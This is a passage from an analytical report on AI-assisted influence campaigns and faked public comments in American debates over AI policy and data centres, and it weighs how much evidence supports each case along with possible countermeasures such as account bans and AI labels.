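There is fairly good evidence that a public relations firm ran Acutus, but much weaker evidence that the AI industry paid for it. Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican firm in New Hampshire, wrote or shared two of the four posts on X. The site covered New Hampshire politics unusually closely and often favoured the interests of Novus's clients. It also quoted Hynes as an expert without mentioning any connection.

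The link to the AI industry is less direct. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes regulations it thinks would constrain AI innovation. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it acts independently of candidates. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* independently confirms the close ties between Targeted Victory and Leading the Future. Johnston inferred that the super PAC may have been using Acutus, partly because the site's AI articles made the same arguments it did.

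Each step in this inference could be wrong. Suppose a reader thinks it 90% likely that Novus ran the site, 60% likely that Targeted Victory commissioned the AI articles if Novus ran the site, and 70% likely that it did so for Leading the Future if both of those are true. The whole chain is then only about 38% likely (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7), even though each step seems more likely than not. Hynes might instead have written about AI out of personal conviction, or to make the site look like a general newspaper.

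PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI". The super PAC's known money came from people close to the company, which does not by itself show that OpenAI was responsible. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found from official filings that the super PAC's $125 million came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders.

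Johnston has a personal stake as well as an institutional one, because he has accused the same political network of running an anonymous account that attacked him. Outside coverage has been more cautious. Futurism repeated the links but conceded that they were not conclusive. Leading the Future and OpenAI have since distanced themselves from Acutus, according to Plagiarism Today, though they would probably do that even if they were involved. By August, the site had published nothing new since Johnston's investigation, which suggests that its operators did not want attention but doesn't show who paid them.

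### Two Chinese operations that used ChatGPT

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They posted these on X through fake accounts, posing as Americans. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments in China as clients.

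Much of the content concerned capacity auctions, in which an electricity grid operator pays power companies to guarantee future supply. The campaign's operators asked for comic strips based on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting and posted them with links to real news stories. The grid operator's auction had in fact reached its maximum permitted price and still fallen short of its reliability target.

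OpenAI called the second cluster "Tech and Tariffs". Its comments and cartoons accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology, and the operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform together. The operators often used the language of China's police and security agencies, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data, although OpenAI's models do not seem to have written those posts.

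OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest rating on the breakout scale, because it stayed on one platform and did not spread. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement, though the operators had hoped for much more. In a work report they asked ChatGPT to edit, they planned trustworthy-looking Facebook personas, advertising, tests of different topics, and backup accounts in case Facebook closed the first ones. The plan resembles the swarms that researchers have warned about, but there is no sign that it attracted an audience.

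OpenAI has an interest in portraying opposition to data centres as partly foreign, and its report serves that interest. Its finding that the posts failed does not, and a similar finding has come from outside the company. In late August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy. X's owner, Elon Musk, also depends on data centres for his AI business. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers who studied Russia's fake local newsfeeds, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots.

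Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. Some people may have seen the posts without reacting, as most viewers do. But X probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers, so they would have had very few viewers. OpenAI had reported the same hashtag, #capacityauction, and similar cartoons, so X and OpenAI were probably describing the same campaign, at least in part.

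X's announcement got 3.2 million views, more than 350 times as many as the campaign's 90 posts would have had in total if each had reached 100 people. The announcement therefore almost certainly did more to bring the campaign to public attention than the posts did.

### Spam about data centres

A bigger stream of AI-generated content about data centres comes from Facebook pages that seem to have no political aim. 404 Media found hundreds of pages with names such as "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin" that published dozens of AI-generated images opposing data centres. A common image, adapted to each state, shows a message mowed into farmland. The Michigan version added a lake and a water tower.

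These pages probably follow public concern about data centres rather than create it, since their owners usually earn money from attention. The images could still strengthen the concern by reminding people of it, and might make data centres the first thing some Facebook users associate with AI.

### Paid posts that look spontaneous

Human influencers have followers, which the Chinese accounts lacked. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation for the Midas Project's publication Model Republic, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to share articles about AI for over a year. The articles formed at least two dozen campaigns, many defending sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China or attacking AI companies as "woke". Only three of the articles urged caution about AI.

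Dowdell traced the campaigns through their links. Clicking one usually sent the user through a tracking address, which contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, before the article opened. Many of these links ended on pages whose addresses gave "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend is a marketing company that promised influencers, in its terms, a fee for each click, sign-up or similar action. The company declined to comment. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links, most of them on subjects other than AI.

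This is good evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts, and reasonable evidence that it paid for them. It is much weaker evidence of who hired Urban Legend. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Nvidia benefited from several campaigns, but somebody else may have bought them. The campaigns attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they did not all serve one company.

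An earlier burst of posts targeted the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would have Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. In January 2026, conservative influencers suddenly began attacking the bill in very similar terms, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. The posts started on January 15, the day after Trump formally approved sales of one of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. The similar wording suggests a common source, though political allies often repeat one another's arguments without being paid to.

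Kertscher (2026) reported in *Manufactured consent* that a recruiter was looking for ordinary people to write posts promoting a $15 billion data centre in Port Washington, Wisconsin. In September the recruiter, a former Republican legislative aide named Scott Becher, approached the software analyst Charles Rathmann. The work required a non-disclosure agreement, and the posts would not be labelled as paid. Becher offered $100 for attending a meeting if Rathmann's application succeeded, but Rathmann refused.

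The data centre is a project of OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage. Becher did not answer requests for comment, and nobody has shown which organisation was paying or how many posts resulted. Vantage said it disclosed its partnerships with creators in line with advertising rules. The evidence for the attempt consists of a document that Kertscher's news organisation saw and Rathmann's account.

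Such posts are astroturfing if the payment stays hidden. They could make support for a project look more common than it is, which matters most in a small town where a few dozen comments might fill a local Facebook group. The recruitment document described the work as "creators and AI", so the plan may have been for AI to write some of the posts.

### Advertising by both sides

The AI industry's political groups have far more money than any of these smaller operations. Leading the Future received $125 million, and Public First Action, which supports AI safety regulation, received $40 million from Anthropic. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million for the midterms to political groups interested in AI policy. This is a different sum from the $187 million that campaigns of all kinds spent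 promoting AI-generated advertisements.

Official filings show the main donors and where the money went. By early November, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Public First Action also funded one super PAC for each party, giving $15.4 million to the Democratic one and $7.9 million to the Republican one.

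It is harder to see where the money went next. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission hid the final recipients of over 90% of their spending by paying new companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026).

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for or against candidates for the investigative group Bellingcat. Many didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First Action also praised candidates of both parties, in language that suited each party's voters.

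These advertisements could change AI policy without changing how important the public thinks AI is. If a candidate who opposes regulation wins because voters like the candidate's record on Trump, Congress gains a vote against regulation and the public agenda stays the same. Leading the Future had reason to avoid the subject of AI, because many Americans distrust it. Public First Action had less reason, since its position on safety rules is popular. It still left AI out of these advertisements, which suggests that even campaigners for regulation did not expect the issue to win many votes.

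Some of the industry's advertising does concern AI directly. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes a post by Build American AI that begins "Data centers are not evil". The group has said it has $50 million in cash. At the $10 per thousand views assumed earlier, that would buy five billion views, or about 19 for each American adult.

Nineteen advertisements is far fewer than the 754 per voter that barely changed votes in the American experiment. But many people have thought less about data centres than about presidential candidates, so each advertisement might have more effect. Repeated advertisements could also make data centres more salient even to viewers who rejected the message, which would be bad for a group trying to calm opposition.

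### Does exposing a foreign campaign discredit a real concern?

The fake Chinese accounts posted links to genuine news about electricity prices, so critics worry that exposing the accounts makes a real concern look like propaganda. Politicians and investors were already claiming foreign influence before OpenAI published its findings. Kevin O'Leary, the main investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that organisers of local protests were proxies for the Chinese government. He later admitted he had none and now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

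Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". Fortune (2026) noted that neither O'Leary nor Burgum gave concrete evidence. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, first published by WIRED, reports that Senator Tom Cotton then asked the Justice Department to investigate. In Alabama, Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor, also blamed Chinese propaganda for some of the opposition (Alabama Daily News, 2026). His Democratic opponent proposed a one-year pause on new data centres.

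Independent researchers had found little evidence of a large campaign. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American left-wing groups were working together against data centres. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the institute offered little direct evidence, and that several of the groups it named denied receiving Chinese money. In June, Linvill said about a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much."

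OpenAI was more careful than the politicians. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations of influence operations, told reporters at a briefing that the operation had not created the debate, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Some headlines implied a larger effect than the evidence supported, which would have misled people who read no further. One was Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), whose text described 200 accounts and acknowledged that opposition to data centres was real.

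The dispute is harder to settle when the amplification is larger. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity, along with AI-generated content farms, on top of "genuine local opposition". Alethea sells analysis of online threats, so it benefits when clients take such threats seriously. Richards accepts that the posts are real but objects that almost all of them translated or repeated American journalists' work. Richards argues that calling this foreign influence makes the ordinary circulation of news look sinister and dissent easier to dismiss.

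Richards is right that a true story does not become false when a Russian account shares it, but accurate posts can still change public priorities. Alethea told Richards that its analysis did not try to measure impact, yet it warned of "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" if the activity continued. Its evidence is too weak to support that forecast.

Andy Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026) reviewed the main claims of foreign influence and also found the evidence weak, arguing that American news coverage and ordinary land-use disputes dwarfed any foreign effort. Masley supports markets and economic growth and thinks much of the hostility to new building is misguided, so the conclusion is not simply a defence of the protesters. Masley did accept that groups funded by a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party had helped to block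 data centres in one or two places, alongside many angry residents. That is political organising, which needs people at council meetings, and it would be weak evidence about online floods even if it were more common.

Even some of China's critics distinguish the bots' campaign from the wider opposition to data centers. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, one said that Beijing was magnifying anger "in what is otherwise an organic opposition movement". The bots had also shared an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a real local news site that could not control who linked to its work.

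There is good evidence that people have used foreign-influence claims to dismiss opponents, but no evidence so far that these claims have swayed the public. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points between surveys in early 2026 and August, a period that included O'Leary's claims, Burgum's remarks and OpenAI's announcement. Opposition might have risen further without them. The accusations may matter more to officials deciding whether to take a protest seriously than to residents who already know their neighbours oppose a project.

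Exposing industry campaigns creates the same problem. A Port Washington resident who supports the data centre for its tax revenue might find that neighbours assume somebody paid for the opinion. Even Becher, the recruiter, may have believed the message, having praised data centres on Facebook in early 2025, long before recruiting began. People who expose a campaign do the least harm to sincere people on either side when they identify particular accounts and state how many people those accounts reached. X did neither in its August announcement.

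### Many attempts, little measured effect

| Campaign | Likely maker | Volume | Known reach | Evidence of who was responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Wire by Acutus | Novus Public Affairs | 94 articles, about 14 on AI | Four links on X, almost no traffic | Circumstantial for Novus, weak for Leading the Future |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Chinese technology company working for provincial governments | Probably includes the 90 posts that Linvill found | Little or no engagement | Good for Chinese origin, less certain for the company |
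| Tech and Tariffs | Operators linked to China's security system | Batches of comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | Good for Chinese origin, no institution identified |
| Influencer campaigns on AI | Urban Legend, for mostly unknown clients | Over 80 influencers, at least two dozen campaigns | Depends on the influencers' followers | Good for Urban Legend, weak for its clients |
| Super PAC advertising | Groups funded by Leading the Future and Public First Action | Over 300 online video campaigns | Bought views | Official filings |

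These cases are strong evidence that people with money or government backing want to influence the AI debate, and that some of them already use AI to do it. They are also good evidence that Acutus and the Chinese accounts did not shift public priorities nationally, because hardly anyone saw their content. The influencers and the advertisements had real audiences, but their effect is unknown because nobody has compared the priorities of people who saw them with those of similar people who did not.

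The timing also makes it doubtful that the Chinese posts mattered. All 90 posts that Linvill found date from January, before the first of the surveys that recorded growing opposition to data centres. Almost nobody saw them, and they are a poor explanation for a rise that continued into summer, when protests and news stories were reaching many more people.

The known cases are probably not typical, because investigators mostly find campaigns that leave obvious traces. Johnston could study Acutus because its operators left their editing tools in the site's public code and emailed a lawyer who knew the subject well. OpenAI could see only the operators who used ChatGPT, and it noted that Chinese strategy favours models that operators run on their own computers. A campaign that used such a model, varied its wording and gained real followers would be much harder to find.

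The failures are therefore better evidence about cheap, careless campaigns than about the most capable ones. Even a skilled campaign would have to reach people, which would show up in platforms' records of views. Platforms could check those records for sudden growth in content about one AI risk, even if they could not tell who made it.

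## Can a flood mislead officials about what the public cares about?

A flood can change policy without changing the public's priorities if officials mistake it for public concern. Legislators and regulators judge what people care about partly from letters, emails and formal comments, and a campaign can send thousands of these under the names of people who never wrote them. There is good evidence that campaigns do this, and strong signs of it in a dispute over an AI data centre. There is much less evidence that such messages have changed a decision, because the officials usually had other reasons to decide as they did.

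### Why an inbox is easier to flood than a feed

A post on social media has to get past a ranking system before anyone sees it, but a public agency accepts almost every comment. In the earlier example, 9,000 obscure posts raised electricity's share of views only from 25% to 31%. The same 9,000 messages sent to one regulator could easily outnumber all the others it receives on the subject.

Officials may also take each letter as a sign that many other people feel the same way. Suppose a legislator assumes that one in 1,000 people who care about an issue will write about it. That legislator would take 20 letters to mean that 20,000 people care. If a campaign adds 200 invented letters, the estimate rises to 220,000. Few legislators do this calculation, but many reason in roughly this way.

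In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner argue that mail has long been a strong signal of an issue's salience because letters take effort to write, and that language models weaken this signal. A legislator who suspects fakes can give every letter less weight, but this also discounts the genuine ones. To bring the estimate from 220 letters back down to 20,000 concerned people, the legislator would have to assume that 11 in every 1,000 write. Under that assumption, 20 genuine letters in a month without a campaign would suggest only about 1,800 concerned people.

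### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General: broadband industry is behind fake FCC comments*.

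Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal and half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, and investigators could not identify who sent another 1.6 million on the same side. The fake comments greatly exaggerated how many people cared enough to write, but they split almost evenly between the two positions.

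The industry's contractors were supposed to find real supporters. According to the legal news site Law & Crime, they planned to recruit most of them through marketing offers, from discounted children's films to free trials of "male enhancement" products, that came with a request to join the campaign. Instead, they copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that those people had agreed. One contractor used details from a data breach. One comment used the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

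Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in total. James found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly about the fraud, though the campaign's organisers ignored warning signs. The contractors had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, so the FCC case was probably not unusual.

The FCC repealed the rules, and James said the campaign had contributed to that. The campaign's documents show what its organisers intended, but they don't establish whether the comments affected the decision. The organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive wrote that Pai could then talk about the large number of comments "supporting his position", which implies that Pai already had one. The comments probably did more to help Pai defend the decision than to mislead him about public opinion.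 Officials who already want to act can use a flood as an excuse, even if they doubt that it is real.

Some legal scholars think the alarm over fake comments is excessive. *Fraudulent malattributed comments in agency rulemaking* calls the reaction "over-wrought" and based on a misunderstanding of how agencies make rules, though it also says agencies should weed out fake comments. American agencies ask for comments mainly to gather information and arguments, not to hold a vote, so a million copies of one argument should count for little more than one. This is reassuring when regulators follow the procedure closely, but less so for elected officials, who have good reason to count the messages they receive.

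The fake comments in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality consultation were easy to spot because the methods used were crude. According to Kreps and Kriner, only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven messages accounted for 38% of the total. But one contractor had already used a text-generation program to write over a million comments, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*.

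### AI-written letters to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators would treat AI-written letters as genuine. In 2020, they asked students to write both left-wing and right-wing letters to legislators about gun control, reproductive rights, education, healthcare, policing and taxes. They gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, which wrote new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, an average of four or five each.

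Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than those written by students. The response rates were nearly identical for gun control and healthcare. On education, the AI-written emails got slightly more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their response rate was about four points lower.

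Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message, so a reply suggests that someone found the message credible. That is reasonable, but a reply doesn't show that the legislator read the email or came to think the issue more important, because an assistant may send the same polite answer to everyone. The students' letters also came from invented constituents, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake letter and did not measure how well offices recognise real voters.

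The experiment shows that one AI-written email can pass as human, but it did not test a flood. If staff received 2,000 emails about loss of control of AI in one week, they might become suspicious even if each email was convincing, or they might conclude that voters had suddenly started to care. Nobody has tested which reaction is more common.

Some legislators noticed mistakes. One letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, and another began as a gun owner's letter but strayed from its argument. Current models rarely make such errors. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for letters without details about the district, but a model can now easily add the name of a local road or school.

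### An air-quality vote in California

In June 2025, the board of the agency that regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted seven to five against a plan for fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reported that the agency had received more than 20,000 emails against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises its use of AI. The agency usually received only a few comments on an agenda item.

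The headline is stronger than the evidence supports. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but nobody has shown how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it had helped real residents voice their concerns. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them sent a message.

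The agency's staff contacted about 175 of the senders to check whether they had sent the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they had not. If those five were a random sample of the senders, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who are surprised to hear that they wrote to a regulator may be more likely to answer. The check is good evidence that some of the emails were unauthorised, but almost no evidence of how many.

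The board also had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had warned that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would face a legal challenge. Klink said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the board meeting to argue for or against them. The result would have been reversed if two members had voted differently, so even a small influence could have been decisive, but the effect of the emails can't be separated from that of these other pressures.

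CleanTechnica (2026) reported that California lawmakers had asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign. It also reported that a business-backed group had used Speak4, another AI-assisted platform, to email board members of the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator. In North Carolina, a run of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline made county commissioners suspect an organised campaign. None of these disputes was about AI policy, but anyone campaigning on AI could buy the same services.

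### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

The clearest case involving AI comes from Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI data centre under construction in southern New Mexico. Its developers need a state air-quality permit for its gas-powered fuel cells. In June 2026, three residents told Source NM that canvassers for the project had approached them, and that they soon received emails thanking them for comments they had not knowingly made. Their names were on identical letters of support. Several elected officials then made similar complaints.

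The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments on the permit. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*, reported the results:

| Group of comments | Number | Where they came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same letter supporting the project | 10,000 to 10,600 | About 9,000 internet addresses, mostly one comment each |
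| Comments mostly opposing the permit | About 4,700 | 17 internet addresses |
| Comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations | 22 | One computer |

At least 2,100 comments, about 12% of the total, fell outside the two large groups. Torrez concluded that a substantial share did not come from members of the public acting on their own, but said the analysis did not establish who was responsible or what they intended.

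Each pattern has an innocent explanation and a suspicious one. Real supporters could have sent thousands of comments, one from each address, by clicking a button on the project's website, which offered a ready-made letter. But most of the form letters listed phone numbers from outside New Mexico, so many of the senders may have lived elsewhere or never existed. The 17 addresses could belong to a few people inventing opponents, or to campaign groups that collected genuine comments and passed them on.

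Complaints alone would have suggested a much smaller problem. By August, the state's environment department had heard of only about 42 possibly fraudulent comments, according to News From The States. Oracle referred to allegations about "a small number of submissions", and said the project's website had also forwarded hundreds of comments opposing the project. Complaints probably understate the problem, because people can complain only if they find out that somebody used their name. But Torrez's figures could overstate it, because they include form letters from people who may have sincerely agreed with them.

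The comments may already have affected the official process. Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* that the department decided to hold a public hearing after high public interest and complaints about misused names. Torrez asked the department to seek a ruling on whether the suspect comments should count towards "significant public interest". If they do, a flood of support could help bring about a hearing that the project's supporters don't want, because comments on either side make an issue look important. Officials were still under pressure over the permit's timetable at the end of October, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

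There is no evidence that AI wrote any of these comments, and copying one letter 10,000 times did not require it. AI could have made the pattern much harder to see by writing a different letter for each supporter, though it would not have hidden the internet addresses or phone numbers.

### Real citizens who use AI

A comment written with AI can still express a real person's view. Someone who struggles with formal English might ask a chatbot to turn a complaint about a noisy data centre into a letter, and the official who reads it learns about a real concern. In Britain, an AI service lets people register an objection to housing projects and sends it to every project under review. These objections also come from real people, who may never have heard of most of the projects.

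Such tools can still mislead officials about how much people care. Officials can tell that the sender of a traditional form letter did little more than sign it. Software that turns each click into a unique letter makes 20,000 people who spent ten seconds look like 20,000 who spent half an hour. Because writing is easier, more of the people who care will write, so *r* rises in the earlier formula and each letter stands for fewer silent people. An official who doesn't know this will overestimate the issue's salience, even though every name is real.

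Invented citizens cause a more basic error, because officials attribute opinions to people who may have none or hold the opposite view. Officials need to know whether a real person agreed to each message and how much effort the message took, and software that detects AI-written text can't determine either.

### Does Congress follow public discussion of AI?

Officials also see public opinion on social media. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether attention to AI in Congress follows public discussion of it. The data, from 2017 to 2019, included 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keywords to identify posts about innovation, ethics, or competition with countries such as China, and a post could fit more than one group.

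The first test was whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows how many more posts they made when public posts on the same subject rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical fluctuation.

| Subject | Extra posts by Congress per week | Change from the average week | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI in general | 1.49 | +22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | +20% | 0.015 |
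| Ethics | 0.26 | +13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | +4% | 0.733 |

Congress influenced the public much less, with a corresponding change of about 2%. Schiff then modeled the public, Congress and the newspaper together using vector autoregression, accounting for the previous two weeks. The pattern was similar, and public attention explained 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

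Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general and to innovation, but has no special influence on its attention to ethics. Other figures support this. Ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, while its share of public posts rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Something other than Twitter users' interest in ethics must explain most of the increase in Congress's posts about it.

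The test is less conclusive about ethics. Its P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −5% to +31%, which includes the 20% estimate for innovation. Congress posted about ethics only about twice a week on average, so a real effect would be hard to detect. It is safer to conclude that Schiff found no clear public influence on ethics than that the public had none.

The result on AI in general is more relevant to a flood. If members of Congress respond to the volume of discussion, they might respond the same way to accounts that merely look like the public. But Schiff warns that outside events, which the models did not include, could have drawn the attention of both the public and Congress. A 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. Schiff's data also counted anyone who used the hashtag as the public, and these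 people were probably more interested in technology than most voters.

The effect was small in practical terms, too. Congress as a whole published one or two extra posts a week, and a post takes much less work than a hearing or a bill. Real public discussion also tends to come with news stories and calls from constituents, which fake accounts would have to imitate.

### What staff think voters care about

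Congressional staff did not seem to overestimate how much voters cared about AI in spring 2026. Six percent of senior staff put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues, which is close to what open-ended polls of voters suggest. Another 14% chose energy, which may include some concern about data centres' electricity use. If anyone had tried to convince staff that voters were preoccupied with AI, they had not succeeded by then.

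The same Punchbowl News survey gives reason to doubt staff estimates in general. Staff from both parties estimated which issues would matter most to Americans, yet 55% of Democratic staff put healthcare in the top three, compared with 20% of Republican staff. For energy, the figures were 8% and 19%. Staff may assume that voters share their own party's priorities, or they may hear mostly from people who do.

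A flood could be much more effective if it matches what staff already believe. Staff who think voters worry about energy prices may accept 500 emails about data centres as confirmation, while staff who don't may suspect a campaign. Schiff suggests that policymakers may listen only to the messages they consider suitable. Opinion polls could help settle such disagreements, but fake respondents can distort online polls too.

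## Which countermeasures would reduce a flood's effect?

Limiting how many people see a flood would probably protect public priorities better than labelling AI-generated content or limiting how much of it people can make. Researchers have tested labels more than any other measure and found little effect on belief, interest or opinion. No known study has tested whether any countermeasure stops people's priorities from changing, so the case for each one depends on evidence about the step it acts on, such as making the content or seeing it.

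### Banning the accounts that write it

Companies that run AI models can read their users' prompts and ban people who run covert campaigns, as OpenAI did with the two Chinese operations in the AI debate. Bans place almost no burden on the public, and companies can help one another by publishing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how an Anthropic report helped OpenAI link an influence operation to an operator it had banned the year before.

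That case also shows how bans fail, since the operator had moved from one company's model to another's. Operators can avoid bans entirely by downloading an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run. No company can then see their prompts or close their account.

Bans can also come late. The first known article by one of the Iranian operation's invented reporters appeared about 15 months before OpenAI announced its ban, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

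Making AI text more expensive would not help much either. In the earlier estimate, 100,000 posts cost $300 to write, so a tenfold price increase would add only $2,700. Weedon and colleagues mention that AI companies could also limit bulk publishing and fully automated posting. This might slow people who run spam pages with ordinary commercial tools, but a skilled operator could write the posting software without help.

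### Labels and provenance data

If people knew which posts AI had made, they might pay less attention to them. Platforms can find out from provenance data, which is information attached to a file that records how the file was made and by whom. An image generator can attach a digitally signed record to each picture, which a platform can read and use to show users a label. Anyone can delete such a record, so some companies also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in a picture, sound or text that software can detect.

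Platforms label AI-generated media only part of the time. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made content with ten popular AI tools and uploaded it to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All the uploads carried standard provenance signals, but the platforms labelled only 61% of them and often stripped out the signals afterwards. The researchers also had experts examine 500 public posts on subjects that EU law links to risks for society. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

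This is still an improvement. In a 2025 audit of AI-run TikTok accounts that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, TikTok labelled 1% of the posts, while the accounts' owners labelled or disclosed AI use in about 42%. The audits covered different kinds of content, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Labelling only some AI-generated media may make unlabelled content more convincing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on warnings attached to disputed content. When only some items carried a warning, people found the others more credible, even after the researchers explained how they had chosen which items to label. If AI labels work the same way, a platform that labels 61 of 100 AI-made pictures could make the other 39 look real.

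Labels will also become less informative as AI use becomes ordinary. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. Labels on that many posts would not help a reader spot a flood. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has suggested labelling real media instead, according to Weedon and colleagues. That might work for photographs, but most people who write with AI edit the result, so text rarely divides neatly into real and synthetic.

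### Two experiments with AI labels

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

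The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it might have cut persuasion by up to about a fifth, but probably did much less. People who saw the label gave the message similar accuracy ratings to people who saw no label, and said they were as likely to share it.

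*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a small effect of labeling in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

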